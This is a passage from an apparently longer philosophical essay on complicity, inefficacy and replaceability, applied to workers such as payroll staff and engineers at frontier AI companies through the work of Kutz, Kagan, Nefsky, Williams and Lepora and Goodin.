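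Petersson's argument seems to count too many people as causes. If a pilot was carrying a letter from his mother, she changed some tiny detail of the Dresden raid by posting it. Petersson answered that making such a difference is necessary for being a cause but not sufficient, so his argument doesn't make her one. He claimed only that Dresden is not a counterexample to the view that complicity requires causation, not that he had proved that view, and he seems to be right.

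He also thought that a theory based on intentions leaves out some people who are to blame. The cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed after years of overfishing. The fishermen had no common project, and the stock would have collapsed even if any one trawler had stayed in port. If that means no fisherman was causally responsible, and collective responsibility requires a shared intention, then nobody is to blame. Lawson would reply that the fishermen knew what they were contributing to. But since they had no shared goal, we can identify the contributors only by finding out who caught the fish. Lawson's principle therefore seems to need causation in exactly the cases where it goes beyond Kutz's.

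The sleeping look-out is a harder case for the causal view than Dresden, because she is supposed to have had no effect at all. Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, doubts that people imagine the case this way. The other robbers believed that somebody was keeping watch, which would have made them bolder and the mastermind more willing to go ahead. Jensen then removes that effect by supposing that everyone, including the look-out, knows in advance that she will sleep through the robbery, and that her presence encourages nobody. In that version, it is difficult to hold her responsible for anything except failing to call the police.

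But the revision removes the look-out's part as well as her effect. If nobody expects her to keep watch, she has no part that she could intend to do, so neither Kutz nor Bazargan has to count her as a participant. Jensen's other case, adapted from Kutz, is a fairer test. Five gang members volunteer to shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent, and because of a mix-up one of them has a practice cartridge that fires no bullet. She does her part, but it has no effect. Jensen agrees that she seems responsible, but thinks this is because she helped to create a threat, since anyone would have expected her shot to be dangerous. If she had known that her rifle would not fire a bullet, she would have been a bystander holding a useless weapon.

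That explains why someone might be allowed to stop her before she fires. It is less convincing as an account of whether she shares responsibility afterwards for a death that the other four caused. On Jensen's view she tried to kill the prisoner and failed, whereas on Kutz's she took part in killing him. Counting the creation of a threat as a causal contribution also loosens the causal view so much that it comes close to Kutz's idea of potential causation. A paper summarised in Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* goes further, arguing that soldiers who are responsible for trying to contribute to an unjust war are liable whatever they actually contributed.

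Jensen's objection about degrees of complicity is stronger. Bazargan measures a role by how much its holder is supposed to contribute, and cites the high cost of training military specialists as evidence. Jensen points out that a look-out who spent millions on binoculars with broken lenses would not become more central to the robbery. Spending matters only as a sign of the effect people expect. So Bazargan still relies on causation to explain why some participants are more responsible than others, even if participation alone is enough to make someone responsible. Lazar (2016), in *Complicity, collectives, and killing in war*, also rejects the argument that complicity makes all and only unjust soldiers liable.

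*Co-responsibility for Individualists* (Atenasio, 2018) makes a deeper complaint, that the leading intention-based theories offer no compelling reason why one person should answer for what another does. Bazargan-Forward's 2017 handbook chapter *Complicity* tries to supply one, but concedes that most ordinary complicity is just causing harm through other people. On its account, someone who agrees to act at my request becomes my agent, and I can be answerable for what they foreseeably do towards the goal I set.

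In the chapter's example, a villain asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin and collects far more than she needs, so one donor's money is never used. On the causal view, this donor's gift is like the crowbar that reached the prison after the escape. Bazargan-Forward still holds the donor liable for the murder, because she and the others cooperated to bring it about. In *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, Blomberg (2024) replies that this kind of accountability is causal after all. Even if Blomberg is wrong, the argument works only for people who have authorised or agreed to something, a much smaller group than everyone whose work helps.

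### What an act expresses

Some philosophers think that a person can be implicated by what her act expresses about her or the attitude it shows towards the victims. Kutz allows that people can do their part in a group by expressing their membership, as voters express that they belong to a political community. Jensen doubts that such expression could make anyone responsible for serious harm. Someone who shouts for murder at a rally shows a vile attitude, but does not share responsibility for killings he contributed nothing to.

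Some philosophers think consumers can be complicit in a firm's wrongdoing by participating in it, even when their purchases have no effect. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives the example of Carla, who discovers that a national chain sells dresses made by enslaved children. The chain sells a million of them a year and would stop only if sales fell below 10,000, so her purchase makes no difference. Adrienne Martin thinks a buyer like Carla joins the group of customers whose combined demand encourages the firm, and David Schwartz thinks she joins a larger collective that includes the firm itself.

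Kutz disagrees with both, because Carla just wants a dress. She isn't trying to help the chain make a profit, and she probably isn't thinking about its other customers. The chain's employees, however, share the goal of finding products and selling them at a profit, and each does part of the work, so by Kutz's reasoning they bear some responsibility for the slavery. The same distinction between employees and customers applies directly to AI companies' staff and users.

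Katz holds that Carla is complicit anyway, because her purchase is a tiny causal contribution even though it wasn't necessary to the chain. But a contribution that small gives her only a weak reason not to buy the dress, so he adds other reasons. Buying it may damage her integrity by conflicting with her own conviction that slavery is evil. Julia Driver suggests that being willing to take small parts in other people's wrongs is a bad trait in itself. And if Carla could easily afford a dress made by well-treated workers, buying this one shows disregard for the enslaved children, even if they never hear of it.

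Katz calls such disrespect an offence rather than a clear wrong. He also considers a version of Carla who campaigns against sweatshops but buys the dress anyway. He says she could still express a little more concern, but so could almost anyone at any time, and it is hard to see why she in particular should feel accused. His expressive reasons add to the causal account without replacing it. Someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop expresses much the same indifference as the original Carla, but Katz doesn't think that person takes part in the slavery.

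### The three cases as participants

The payroll administrator's motives do not affect her causal contribution to the model, but they can affect whether she takes part in building it. If she joined because she believes in the company's mission of developing powerful AI carefully, she intends her work as part of that project, and on Kutz's principle she is accountable for the harm the project does. Kutz could describe a payroll colleague who wants only a wage as doing her part in paying the staff or in building models, and he would probably hold her less accountable, like the engineer in the mine company.

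So the sincere believer in safety is more closely implicated than the colleague who doesn't care. Kutz could reply that her good aims should count in her favour in deciding how much to blame her. Bazargan avoids the oddity because both women act in the same role and so participate equally. The role is minor, so neither bears much responsibility. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers another reason to judge them leniently, since it traces complicity to a professional role's dependence on the organisation's principles, and payroll is much the same job at an AI company as at a hospital.

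On the causal view, a colleague who could have run October's payroll but never had to contributed nothing. On Bazargan's account, if standing in is part of his job, he participates just as much as the person who ran it. But participation, unlike causation, is limited by what the shared project includes. If executives secretly released a model after a failed safety test, the staff's shared project would not obviously include that release. Bazargan leaves a similar question open about soldiers whose comrades commit war crimes without authorisation.

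The two views can disagree about whether the tooling engineer is complicit. If he is an employee and finishes a repair after the company has switched to another scheduler, his repair contributed nothing, but he was still doing his part. If he maintains open-source software in the evenings and the company trains a model with it, he contributed to the model without taking part in building it, because his project is the one he shares with the other maintainers. Lawson would count him as complicit once he knew who was using his code and what might come of it.

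The job-board editor may share no project with the company. If she works out the listing with its recruiter, they share the goal of filling a vacancy. For the recruiter, this is part of the larger goal of building models, which the editor need not have. If she copies vacancies from the company's website, she and the company don't share even the goal of filling them. Bazargan-Forward describes someone with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery and distracts the police without the robbers knowing. The law can convict her as an accomplice, but she isn't acting together with them. An editor whose listings lead to hires is in a similar position, though she has no grudge. The causal view can count her as a contributor, but Kutz's view cannot.

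Lawson's principle could still apply to her, provided she knows what the hires may lead to. But if nobody applied through her listings, neither a common project nor an effect connects her to the company's wrong. The only remaining complaint would be that listing the jobs expressed approval of the employer.

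## Small contributions and replaceable workers

On either account of complicity, an indirect contributor can still object that refusing would have changed nothing. Ann helped cause the car to move even though Ben and Cat could have moved it without her, but that doesn't settle whether she had any reason to stop pushing. A payroll administrator at a frontier AI company can make this objection by saying either that her part is too small to matter or that someone else would take the job.

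The excuse that a contribution is small differs from the excuse that someone else would have made it anyway, though people often treat them as one. The philosopher Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments for thinking that a single act counts for little. Either excuse can apply without the other. A vote in a national election is a tiny contribution, but nobody else may cast it. A chemist who designs a nerve gas contributes a great deal, even if a rival would have designed the same gas a month later.

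In the case of the car, Ben's and Cat's pushes support the first excuse, which relies on overdetermination, where there are more than enough contributions for the outcome and no single one is needed. Dan, who stood ready on the pavement, supports the second excuse, which relies on replaceability. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. The surplus contributions in an overdetermined case actually happen, whereas a replacement contributes only if the first person drops out.

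### Beans and torture machines

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells an example of Glover's in which a hundred bandits come upon a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have qualms about another raid, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans. One bean more or less gives nobody any noticeable pleasure. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers have lost as much as they did the week before.

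Glover thought the bandits went wrong by treating a loss too small to notice as no loss at all. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains his alternative, the Principle of Divisibility, which counts each person's harm as a fraction of the whole harm instead of zero. The hundred bandits together took a hundred lunches, so each did the harm of taking one lunch, as in the first raid.

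Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, until the pain is severe, though no single turn makes a noticeable difference. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

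In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks which acts belong to the set that together causes a harm. A torturer could argue that pressing his button made no difference, so his act isn't in the set. Parfit tried to define the set more exactly, but later admitted that his definition excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

Glover's fractions have a different problem. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines five people who together save 25 lives, although four of them could have saved everyone. Dividing the credit equally gives each rescuer five lives. The fifth rescuer would then seem right to join the others even if she could instead have saved one person whom nobody else would reach. But joining them saves nobody, because the other four are enough. Dividing responsibility among many people is therefore a poor guide to what any of them should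 do, even if it is useful for assigning blame afterwards.

### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, so he needs to find some difference that each small act makes, and he looks for it in thresholds. A butcher might order another crate of 25 chickens from the farm each time he has sold 25. Most purchases then have no effect on the farm, but one in every 25 leads it to raise and slaughter another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so she should expect her purchase to cause, on average, one chicken's suffering.

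The size of the crate makes no difference to this result. If every T contributions trigger a harm of T × h, one contribution has a 1/T chance of triggering it, and

expected harm = 1/T × (T × h) = h

where h is the average harm per contribution. With crates of 100 the customer is less likely to trigger an order, but the order would be correspondingly bigger.

Kagan then clarifies that if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, every customer makes a difference, and otherwise nobody does. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, all of them make a difference, not just the 25th, because the butcher would not have placed the order if any one of them had not bought a chicken. If 67 people buy chickens, not even the 50th customer makes a difference, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. A customer who knows nothing about the total should again put the chance of making a difference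 at 1 in 25.

The tooling engineer's repairs fit this pattern. Suppose researchers settle one question about the next model's design for every 40 experiments they finish, and a repair to the scheduler lets them finish one more. That extra experiment will probably settle nothing, but it has a 1 in 40 chance of settling a question sooner, so on average the repair contributes a fortieth of a design decision. An engineer who makes dozens of such repairs each year can't plausibly say that none of them matters.

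Kagan accepts an exception to the formula. If a customer learns from reliable informants that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, she knows that her purchase will trigger nothing. A consequentialist then has no objection to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. The excuse "my part makes no difference" can therefore be sound only for someone with good evidence about where the thresholds are.

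Kagan argues that this reasoning also applies to the torturers, even though no single press of the button seems to make a difference that a victim could feel. Suppose a victim is asked after each increase whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end. If no increase felt different from the one before, his answer could never change, and he would still say no when he was in agony. So at least one increase must be noticeable, and each torturer runs some risk of causing it.

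Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reports Nefsky's reply that Kagan's argument is a version of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Nefsky thinks philosophers have to solve the paradox and can't use it to prove that a sharp boundary exists. This dispute matters little for AI work because there are plenty of thresholds. For example, a company either starts a training run this month or puts it off.

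### Slack

Even where thresholds exist, Kagan's formula works only if the person has no idea how close the nearest one is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often have a fairly good idea. His example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online and prints 20,000 at the start of every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and he sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour as stove fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Kagan's reasoning implies that buying one more shirt should lead to about one more shirt being printed. But a purchase makes a difference only if the month's total comes to exactly 18,001, and Richard's sales never get near that.

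Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.4% chance of a freak month in which Richard sells between 18,001 and 20,000 shirts, with every total in that range equally likely. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 is then 1 in 500,000. A purchase that brings the total to 18,001 leads to 5,000 extra shirts, so buying one shirt leads to 0.01 extra shirts on average, whereas Kagan's formula gives one.

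Budolfson thinks that real supply chains work more like Richard's business than like Kagan's butcher. Shops sell out-of-date meat for dog food, wholesalers keep spare stock, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly from the land and money they have. Each stage has some slack that absorbs the effect of one customer, and the slack can be small as long as it is reliable. The chance that the effect gets through several such stages soon becomes negligible, like the chance of casting the deciding vote when everyone knows that one candidate is well ahead.

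The objection succeeds against using 1/T everywhere, but it doesn't show that small contributions never matter. A contribution's expected effect depends on how close the total is to the threshold, and it can also be higher than Kagan's estimate. If Richard had sold 17,995 shirts by the last hour of the month, the expected effect of one more sale could easily be hundreds of extra shirts. Similarly, someone who fixes the scheduler a week before the company decides whether to start a training run may have far more effect than the average repair.

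Payroll work has a lot of slack. If the administrator resigned, colleagues would cover for her or the company would hire an outside firm, and the researchers would put up with a late payment. The scheduler's work has less slack because more experiments are always waiting for chips, so machine time saved quickly becomes extra research. Later bottlenecks can still limit some of that gain, as OpenAI cautioned about its own coding tools.

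Budolfson limits his objection to acts like buying a chicken, which violate nobody's rights directly. He doesn't think inefficacy excuses someone who joins a group assault, because that person violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much anyway. He adds that inefficacy also weakens one common charge of complicity against the buyer. If a single purchase doesn't raise a farm's revenue, the buyer can't be complicit by benefiting the farm. An administrator who processes salaries at an AI company seems closer to the buyer than to the assailant, but the comparison is imperfect because the company pays her to help it.

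### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky accepts that many small acts have no realistic chance of making a difference, but she denies that this makes them useless. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky 2016), she points out that many people who voted for Hillary Clinton thought of their vote as a small step towards getting her elected, though they didn't imagine that the election would come down to it. Nefsky thinks those voters were right and that philosophers have wrongly assumed that helping requires making a difference.

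Her account needs a way to tell help from useless involvement, and Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions for it. An act of a certain type can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts:

1. the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people do acts of that type, and
2. the outcome might occur at least partly because enough people do.

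Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship are bailing out water with buckets, and nobody knows whether they will finish in time. Each bucketful can help, although no single one will decide whether the ship floats. Now suppose the ship also has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late. The passengers may still save the ship if they finish before the pumps start, but their bailing is superfluous because the ship would not have sunk without it.

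Whether an act meets Nefsky's conditions depends on how one describes the type of act. A frontier model could hardly fail to appear because too few people were willing to run payrolls, so if the administrator's act is described as running a payroll, she doesn't help to build the model. But a model could fail to appear because too few people were willing to work for companies that build such models, so if her act is described as working for such a company, she may help to build it. Nefsky's conditions don't determine which description to use. The job board editor's case is less ambiguous, because a shortage of skilled researchers could hold a company back, and her listings help relieve it.

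In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky also objects that the expected-effect approach condemns either too much or too little. The paper compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat, cycles everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's drives produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's and gives the same pleasure, the two drives have the same expected effects, so either both are wrong or neither is. But most people would say that Lavish is doing something wrong and Green is not.

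She concludes that the duty is what Kant called imperfect, so we must refrain often enough, but not every time. An imperfect duty suits the engineer who maintains open-source software in the evenings, since he can choose which projects to work on and how much. It suits an employee less well, because he took the job in a single decision and contributes every working day. This makes him more like Lavish than Green, even if each day's contribution is small.

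Nefsky's view also bears on Kutz's idea of doing one's part. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he won't notice. Someone asks why she should give up her pint if it will make no difference. Telling her that she would be doing her part doesn't help, because she is asking whether pouring in the water is a useful part to do. If "doing her part" means only showing solidarity, she could keep the water and hold up a banner.

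Kutz was mainly asking what people owe after the harm is done, so this does not refute him. In his picnic example, one friend spreads the blanket on a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The second friend may owe the gardener an apology, even though he did nothing he shouldn't have done. An administrator might likewise owe something to the victims of a catastrophe because she worked for the company that caused it, but that would not show that she should have resigned. Showing that would require a claim about what resigning would have achieved, or a reason to resign that doesn't depend on achieving anything.

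Asker doubts that Nefsky has found the first kind of reason. Nefsky objects that the expected-effect approach doesn't cover every case of this kind, and that the reasons it yields are so weak that a minor convenience can outweigh them. Asker argues that the helping account fails by the same standards. In the desert case, if the men will feel exactly the same with or without one woman's pint, saying that it "helps" gives her only a weak reason to go thirsty herself. Nefsky's claim that an act isn't too small to matter just because it isn't decisive is more plausible, because often only the sum of many such acts settles the outcome.

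### George and the next candidate

In Nefsky's ship example, bailing is superfluous because infallible pumps are bound to do the job if the bailers don't. Someone who rejects the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter may therefore still have to accept the excuse that a replacement would step in. Venkatesh also separates the two. He calls the second kind of case pre-emption, in which a similar act with equivalent consequences would take the place of the first. The pre-empted act need not be small.

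In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a doctorate, poor health and a young family, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

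Kagan's formula gives George no reason to refuse the job. Somebody will certainly cross the threshold by taking it, so George's acceptance has no chance of adding a weapons researcher to the world, and its expected harm is zero. The results are better if George accepts, because he needs the money and the other man would work harder. Venkatesh adds that if George isn't sure the rival will accept, taking the job does carry some expected harm, though the rival's greater zeal might cancel it out.

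Williams objected that this way of deciding ignores each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, as distinct from what other people do. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, and under utilitarianism he should set that commitment aside because of what another chemist would do in his place. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. Solzhenitsyn expressed a similar idea when he resolved that the lie should not come into the world through him.

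A critic can reply that George protects his own integrity while other people bear the consequences. If the zealous chemist speeds up the development of a weapon that kills people, George's scruples will not help them. Williams did not deny that consequences count, and his argument is better at explaining why George may refuse than at proving that he must. The argument also depends on how deeply George opposes the work, so a tooling engineer who has never thought much about the matter would need a different reason to leave.

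If the second chemist defends taking the job by pointing to a third who would have taken it, the third can point to a fourth, and so on. Each is right that refusing alone would have changed nothing, but each relies on the others being willing to do what he is excusing in himself. Although this doesn't show that George's refusal would prevent anything, being replaceable can't mean that nobody in the queue did anything wrong. Otherwise, a wrong would become innocent as soon as enough people were willing to commit it. Stewart made the same point about the soldier who keeps watch during a rape. The similar claim that another company will build the technology anyway concerns the principal's justification more than the helper's.

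A replaceable worker has contributed exactly what an irreplaceable one in the same job would have, but her leaving would change less. Replaceability therefore matters more to whether she should leave than to whether she took part.

### What one more worker adds

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to whole careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). A talented graduate who takes a post at a charity usually displaces another good candidate, so she adds only the difference between the good she does and the good the other would have done. If she goes into finance instead and gives away much of her salary, nearly all of her donations are additional, because the banker she displaces would probably have kept the money. He used similar reasoning to answer the objection that some lucrative careers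 do harm. If someone else would have taken the job and done the same harm, that harm is a weaker reason against taking it than it first seems.

George's case is simple because there is exactly one job and somebody will certainly fill it. In the wider labour market, when more people are willing to do a kind of work, employers can pay less and hire more people, while some existing workers leave for better pay elsewhere. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the number of jobs rises when pay falls by 1%.

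Suppose that 3,000 people do a certain kind of work, and that when pay falls by 1%, employers want 1% more workers (d = 1) and 2% fewer people are willing to do the work (s = 2). Thirty more people then become willing to do it at the current wage, an increase of 1%. Pay falls by some percentage x until the number of jobs matches the number of willing workers again. Jobs have then increased by x% and willing workers by (1 − 2x)%, so x = 1 − 2x, and pay falls by a third of 1%. Employers hire 10 more people, and 20 people who would otherwise have done the work do something else.

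In general, one more willing worker raises employment by

d / (s + d)

which here is 1/3. A person who says that someone else would take the job is assuming that the figure is zero, and a person who thinks that she adds a whole worker is assuming that it is one. It is zero only if the number of jobs is fixed whatever the pay, as in George's case, or if there is an unlimited supply of people willing to work at the current wage. It is one if nobody else would enter or leave the work whatever it paid. Most work lies in between. Venkatesh makes a similar point about emissions, where cutting one's own by a tonne probably cuts the world's by less than a tonne, because other people burn some of the fuel instead.

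One more person willing to do a job raises employment in it by about d/(s + d) of a worker, where s and d are the elasticities of labour supply and demand. This fraction will differ a lot between jobs at the same company. Many people can run a payroll, and they can move easily between an AI company, a hospital and a supermarket chain, so s is large. If s were 9 and d were 1, one more willing administrator would add only a tenth of a worker. Experienced pretraining researchers are scarce, and higher pay can't quickly produce many more, so s is small. If s were 0.25 and d were 1, one more willing researcher would add 0.8 of a worker. These elasticities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI companies.

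The formula also measures the change in jobs rather than in work done. If a company would replace a missing employee with software, its demand for staff is elastic, and one more willing worker adds a good deal to its headcount but little to its output. The difference matters more now that AI tools, according to OpenAI, do much of its daily research work.

Workers also differ in ability. Suppose that a newcomer produces a fraction q more than the people she displaces. Her joining then adds about

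d / (s + d) + q

of an ordinary worker's output. Someone 10% better than the people she displaces, in the market with d = 1 and s = 2, adds 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. In George's case the first term is zero and q is negative, since he would work with less zeal than his rival, so his accepting the job would slow the research down. For a payroll administrator q is close to zero as well, because salaries paid correctly by one person are worth no more to the company than salaries paid correctly by another. For the engineer it might be large. Some faults in a scheduler go unnoticed for months until someone unusually good looks at them.

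80,000 Hours now takes a more sceptical view of the replaceability excuse, at least for jobs at AI companies. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) responds to people who say that taking a slightly harmful job there makes no real difference because so many others apply. It argues first that although companies don't choose perfectly, an offer is still evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. Second, high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more able person means that more work gets done.

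Both reasons are good for researchers but weaker for support staff, since the shortage that drives up researchers' salaries doesn't obviously extend to payroll staff. The charity's other claim, that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, is less convincing. If nobody knows whether the figure is 0.1 or 0.8, the uncertainty counts equally against assuming zero and assuming one.

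Its last reason would hold even if the figure were zero. Someone who believes the work is harmful overall has "a strong common-sense moral case" for not doing it herself, even if it would get done anyway. This is close to what Williams said about George. On this view, the excuse has some force as a claim about consequences, but consequences are not all that matters. The reason applies only to people who believe the work is harmful overall, however, and many people at AI companies believe the opposite.

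### How the excuse works on people

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think their choice won't decide the outcome. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy animals that a laboratory no longer needed. If a participant took the money, the researchers had the mouse gassed. Otherwise, they paid for it to live out its life. When people decided alone, 46% took the money.

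Other participants traded in pairs. The seller was given charge of a mouse and the buyer was given €20, and if they agreed on a price, the mouse was killed and they split the money accordingly. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76%. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway fits the larger market best, because a buyer refused by one seller might just trade with another. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this excuse. Traders also shared the decision with a partner, saw other people trading and bargained over a price, and any of these could have made them think less about the mouse. The small gap between 72% and 76% suggests that having more rivals added little to the effect of having a trading partner.

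Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech isolated the question better in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the baseline condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the main condition, people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member chose the money. A member who refused could therefore save the mice only if the other seven refused too. Each person's payment depended only on her own choice.

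People in the groups chose the money significantly more often than people who decided alone. Participants' estimates of how likely their own choice was to be decisive accounted for much of the effect. A second experiment, with a charitable cause in place of the mice, produced the same pattern, which grew stronger when participants repeated the experiment.

The participants were right that their own choices were unlikely to matter. If each of the seven others took the money at the 46% rate that Falk and Szech found among people deciding alone, the chance that all seven would refuse was a little over 1%. At that rate the eight mice would die in more than 99% of groups, even if nobody reasoned that her own choice hardly mattered. But that doesn't excuse the volunteers who took the money for this reason. They were like Glover's bandits, since each could truthfully say that the mice would almost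 certainly have died anyway.

The result depended heavily on the rule that a single person's choice was enough to kill the mice. If a single refusal had been enough to save them, every member would have known that she could save all eight. Routine work at an AI company resembles the first rule, because one clerk's resignation stops nothing while others stay. Exposing a hidden safety failure is closer to the second, since one person with the evidence may be enough. An administrator who is right that her resignation would change nothing can't use the same excuse for staying silent about such a failure.

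## How responsibility changes with distance

Someone who accepts that small and replaceable contributions count can still argue that distance reduces their responsibility. Most people would probably hold the tooling engineer more responsible for a dangerous model than the payroll administrator, and the administrator more than the landlord who rents the company its offices, because each is further from the research than the one before. Courts also tend to treat a cause as weaker the more steps lie between it and the injury.

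The landlord and the engineer differ in more than distance. The landlord probably knows less about the models, and his offices would suit any tenant. The company could find other offices more easily than another good engineer. More people also have to make decisions between the signing of the lease and the release of a model, so the lease is less likely than the engineer's work to lead to one. "Distance" may just be shorthand for these differences. If so, remoteness doesn't excuse a contributor who knows a great deal, is hard to replace and gives specific help.

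### Distance by itself

To see whether distance itself reduces responsibility, we can compare two people who differ only in distance. Suppose a training run needs two pieces of software, and one engineer finishes the first in January while another finishes the second in June. They know the same things about the model, nobody could replace either of them, and each is certain that the other will deliver. The January engineer is further from the finished model, but it is hard to see why he would be less responsible for it. In a real company the June engineer may well be more responsible, but this would be due to differences in knowledge and probability, since by June the staff know more about the model and fewer things could still stop it.

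Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, tests free choices in the same way. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the other, he truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely does so. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions, because he intended the death and it came about as he foresaw. Omar is also fully to blame in the second version, and Stringer may also have wronged Omar by making him a killer.

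Stringer wants the death, whereas indirect contributors to AI don't want a catastrophe. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a reckless or negligent person can also be responsible for what someone else freely does, though less than fully to blame. The person is less to blame because of his state of mind, and would be equally so if he had caused the harm directly.

Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, takes the opposite view of the law. Proximate cause is the legal doctrine that limits liability to causes close enough to an injury. Abrams argues that lawyers should trace backwards from the injury and assign all the responsibility to the nearest responsible cause. A defendant can therefore escape liability by showing that somebody else was a closer cause. An AI company's executives would then bear all the responsibility, and everybody behind them, from the engineer to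 the landlord, would bear none. As a moral rule this excuses too many people, though it may be a sensible way to decide who pays for an injury. Omar is the nearest responsible cause of Mouzone's death, so Stringer, who arranged it, would bear no responsibility.

Generic help can be as necessary to building a model as specific help. The electricity that lights the offices and the scheduler that runs the training may both be indispensable. But the electricity supplier can refuse only by cutting off the whole company, including its safety team, whereas an engineer who works on the scheduler could decline to work on one training run. So the specificity of the help matters more to how much a refusal would disrupt than to how much the help contributes.

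### Lepora and Goodin's factors

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat distance as one ingredient among several. In their account, the blame for an act of complicity depends on four factors:

1. how bad the principal's wrong is
2. how far the helper is responsible for her own act, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the thing was wrong
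3. how much she contributed, or might have
4. how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

Lepora and Goodin describe blameworthiness as a function of these factors. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper with no responsibility for her act gets no blame, because both terms of the formula are then zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds instead that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy. Under the formula, a helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first term can still be above zero.

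Under the formula, the person further from the harm can also be more to blame. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots and kills another woman, and Jim does so. Jim did the worse thing, but he acted under duress, while Sam acted freely. So Lepora and Goodin blame Sam more, although he is a step further from the death.

Distance affects the formula mainly through the third factor, which includes centrality and proximity. An act's centrality is the share of the wrong's total probability that comes from scenarios that depend on the act. If a burglary has a 0.3 probability of happening through a door that only one accomplice can unlock and a 0.1 probability of happening through a window, the accomplice's centrality is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

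Proximity is the act's place in the causal chain. Lepora and Goodin think it matters because an act is less certain to lead to the wrong if many "chance and choice nodes" are still to come. On this view, a later person's free choice counts in the same way as chance. Centrality and proximity can then be combined in one calculation. If a burglary has a 0.4 chance of happening, and an accomplice is needed in three quarters of the cases where it happens, she raises its probability by 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3.

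Some other factors in a person's contribution have little to do with how near they are to the wrong. One is whether an early act is hard to reverse and locks in what follows, as it can be when a finance manager signs a ten-year contract for a data centre that the company can pay for only by training ever larger models. Another is whether the person made the plan or only followed it. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, though their roles are very different. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a later summary by Lepora and Goodin, adds how often the person contributes.

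The weakest part of the formula is the shared-purpose term, because it doesn't depend on badness or contribution. It adds the same amount for someone who shares a shoplifter's purpose as for someone who shares a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already accounts for how bad the purpose is. When a person's contribution is tiny, this term can easily outweigh the rest of the formula.

### Formal and material cooperation

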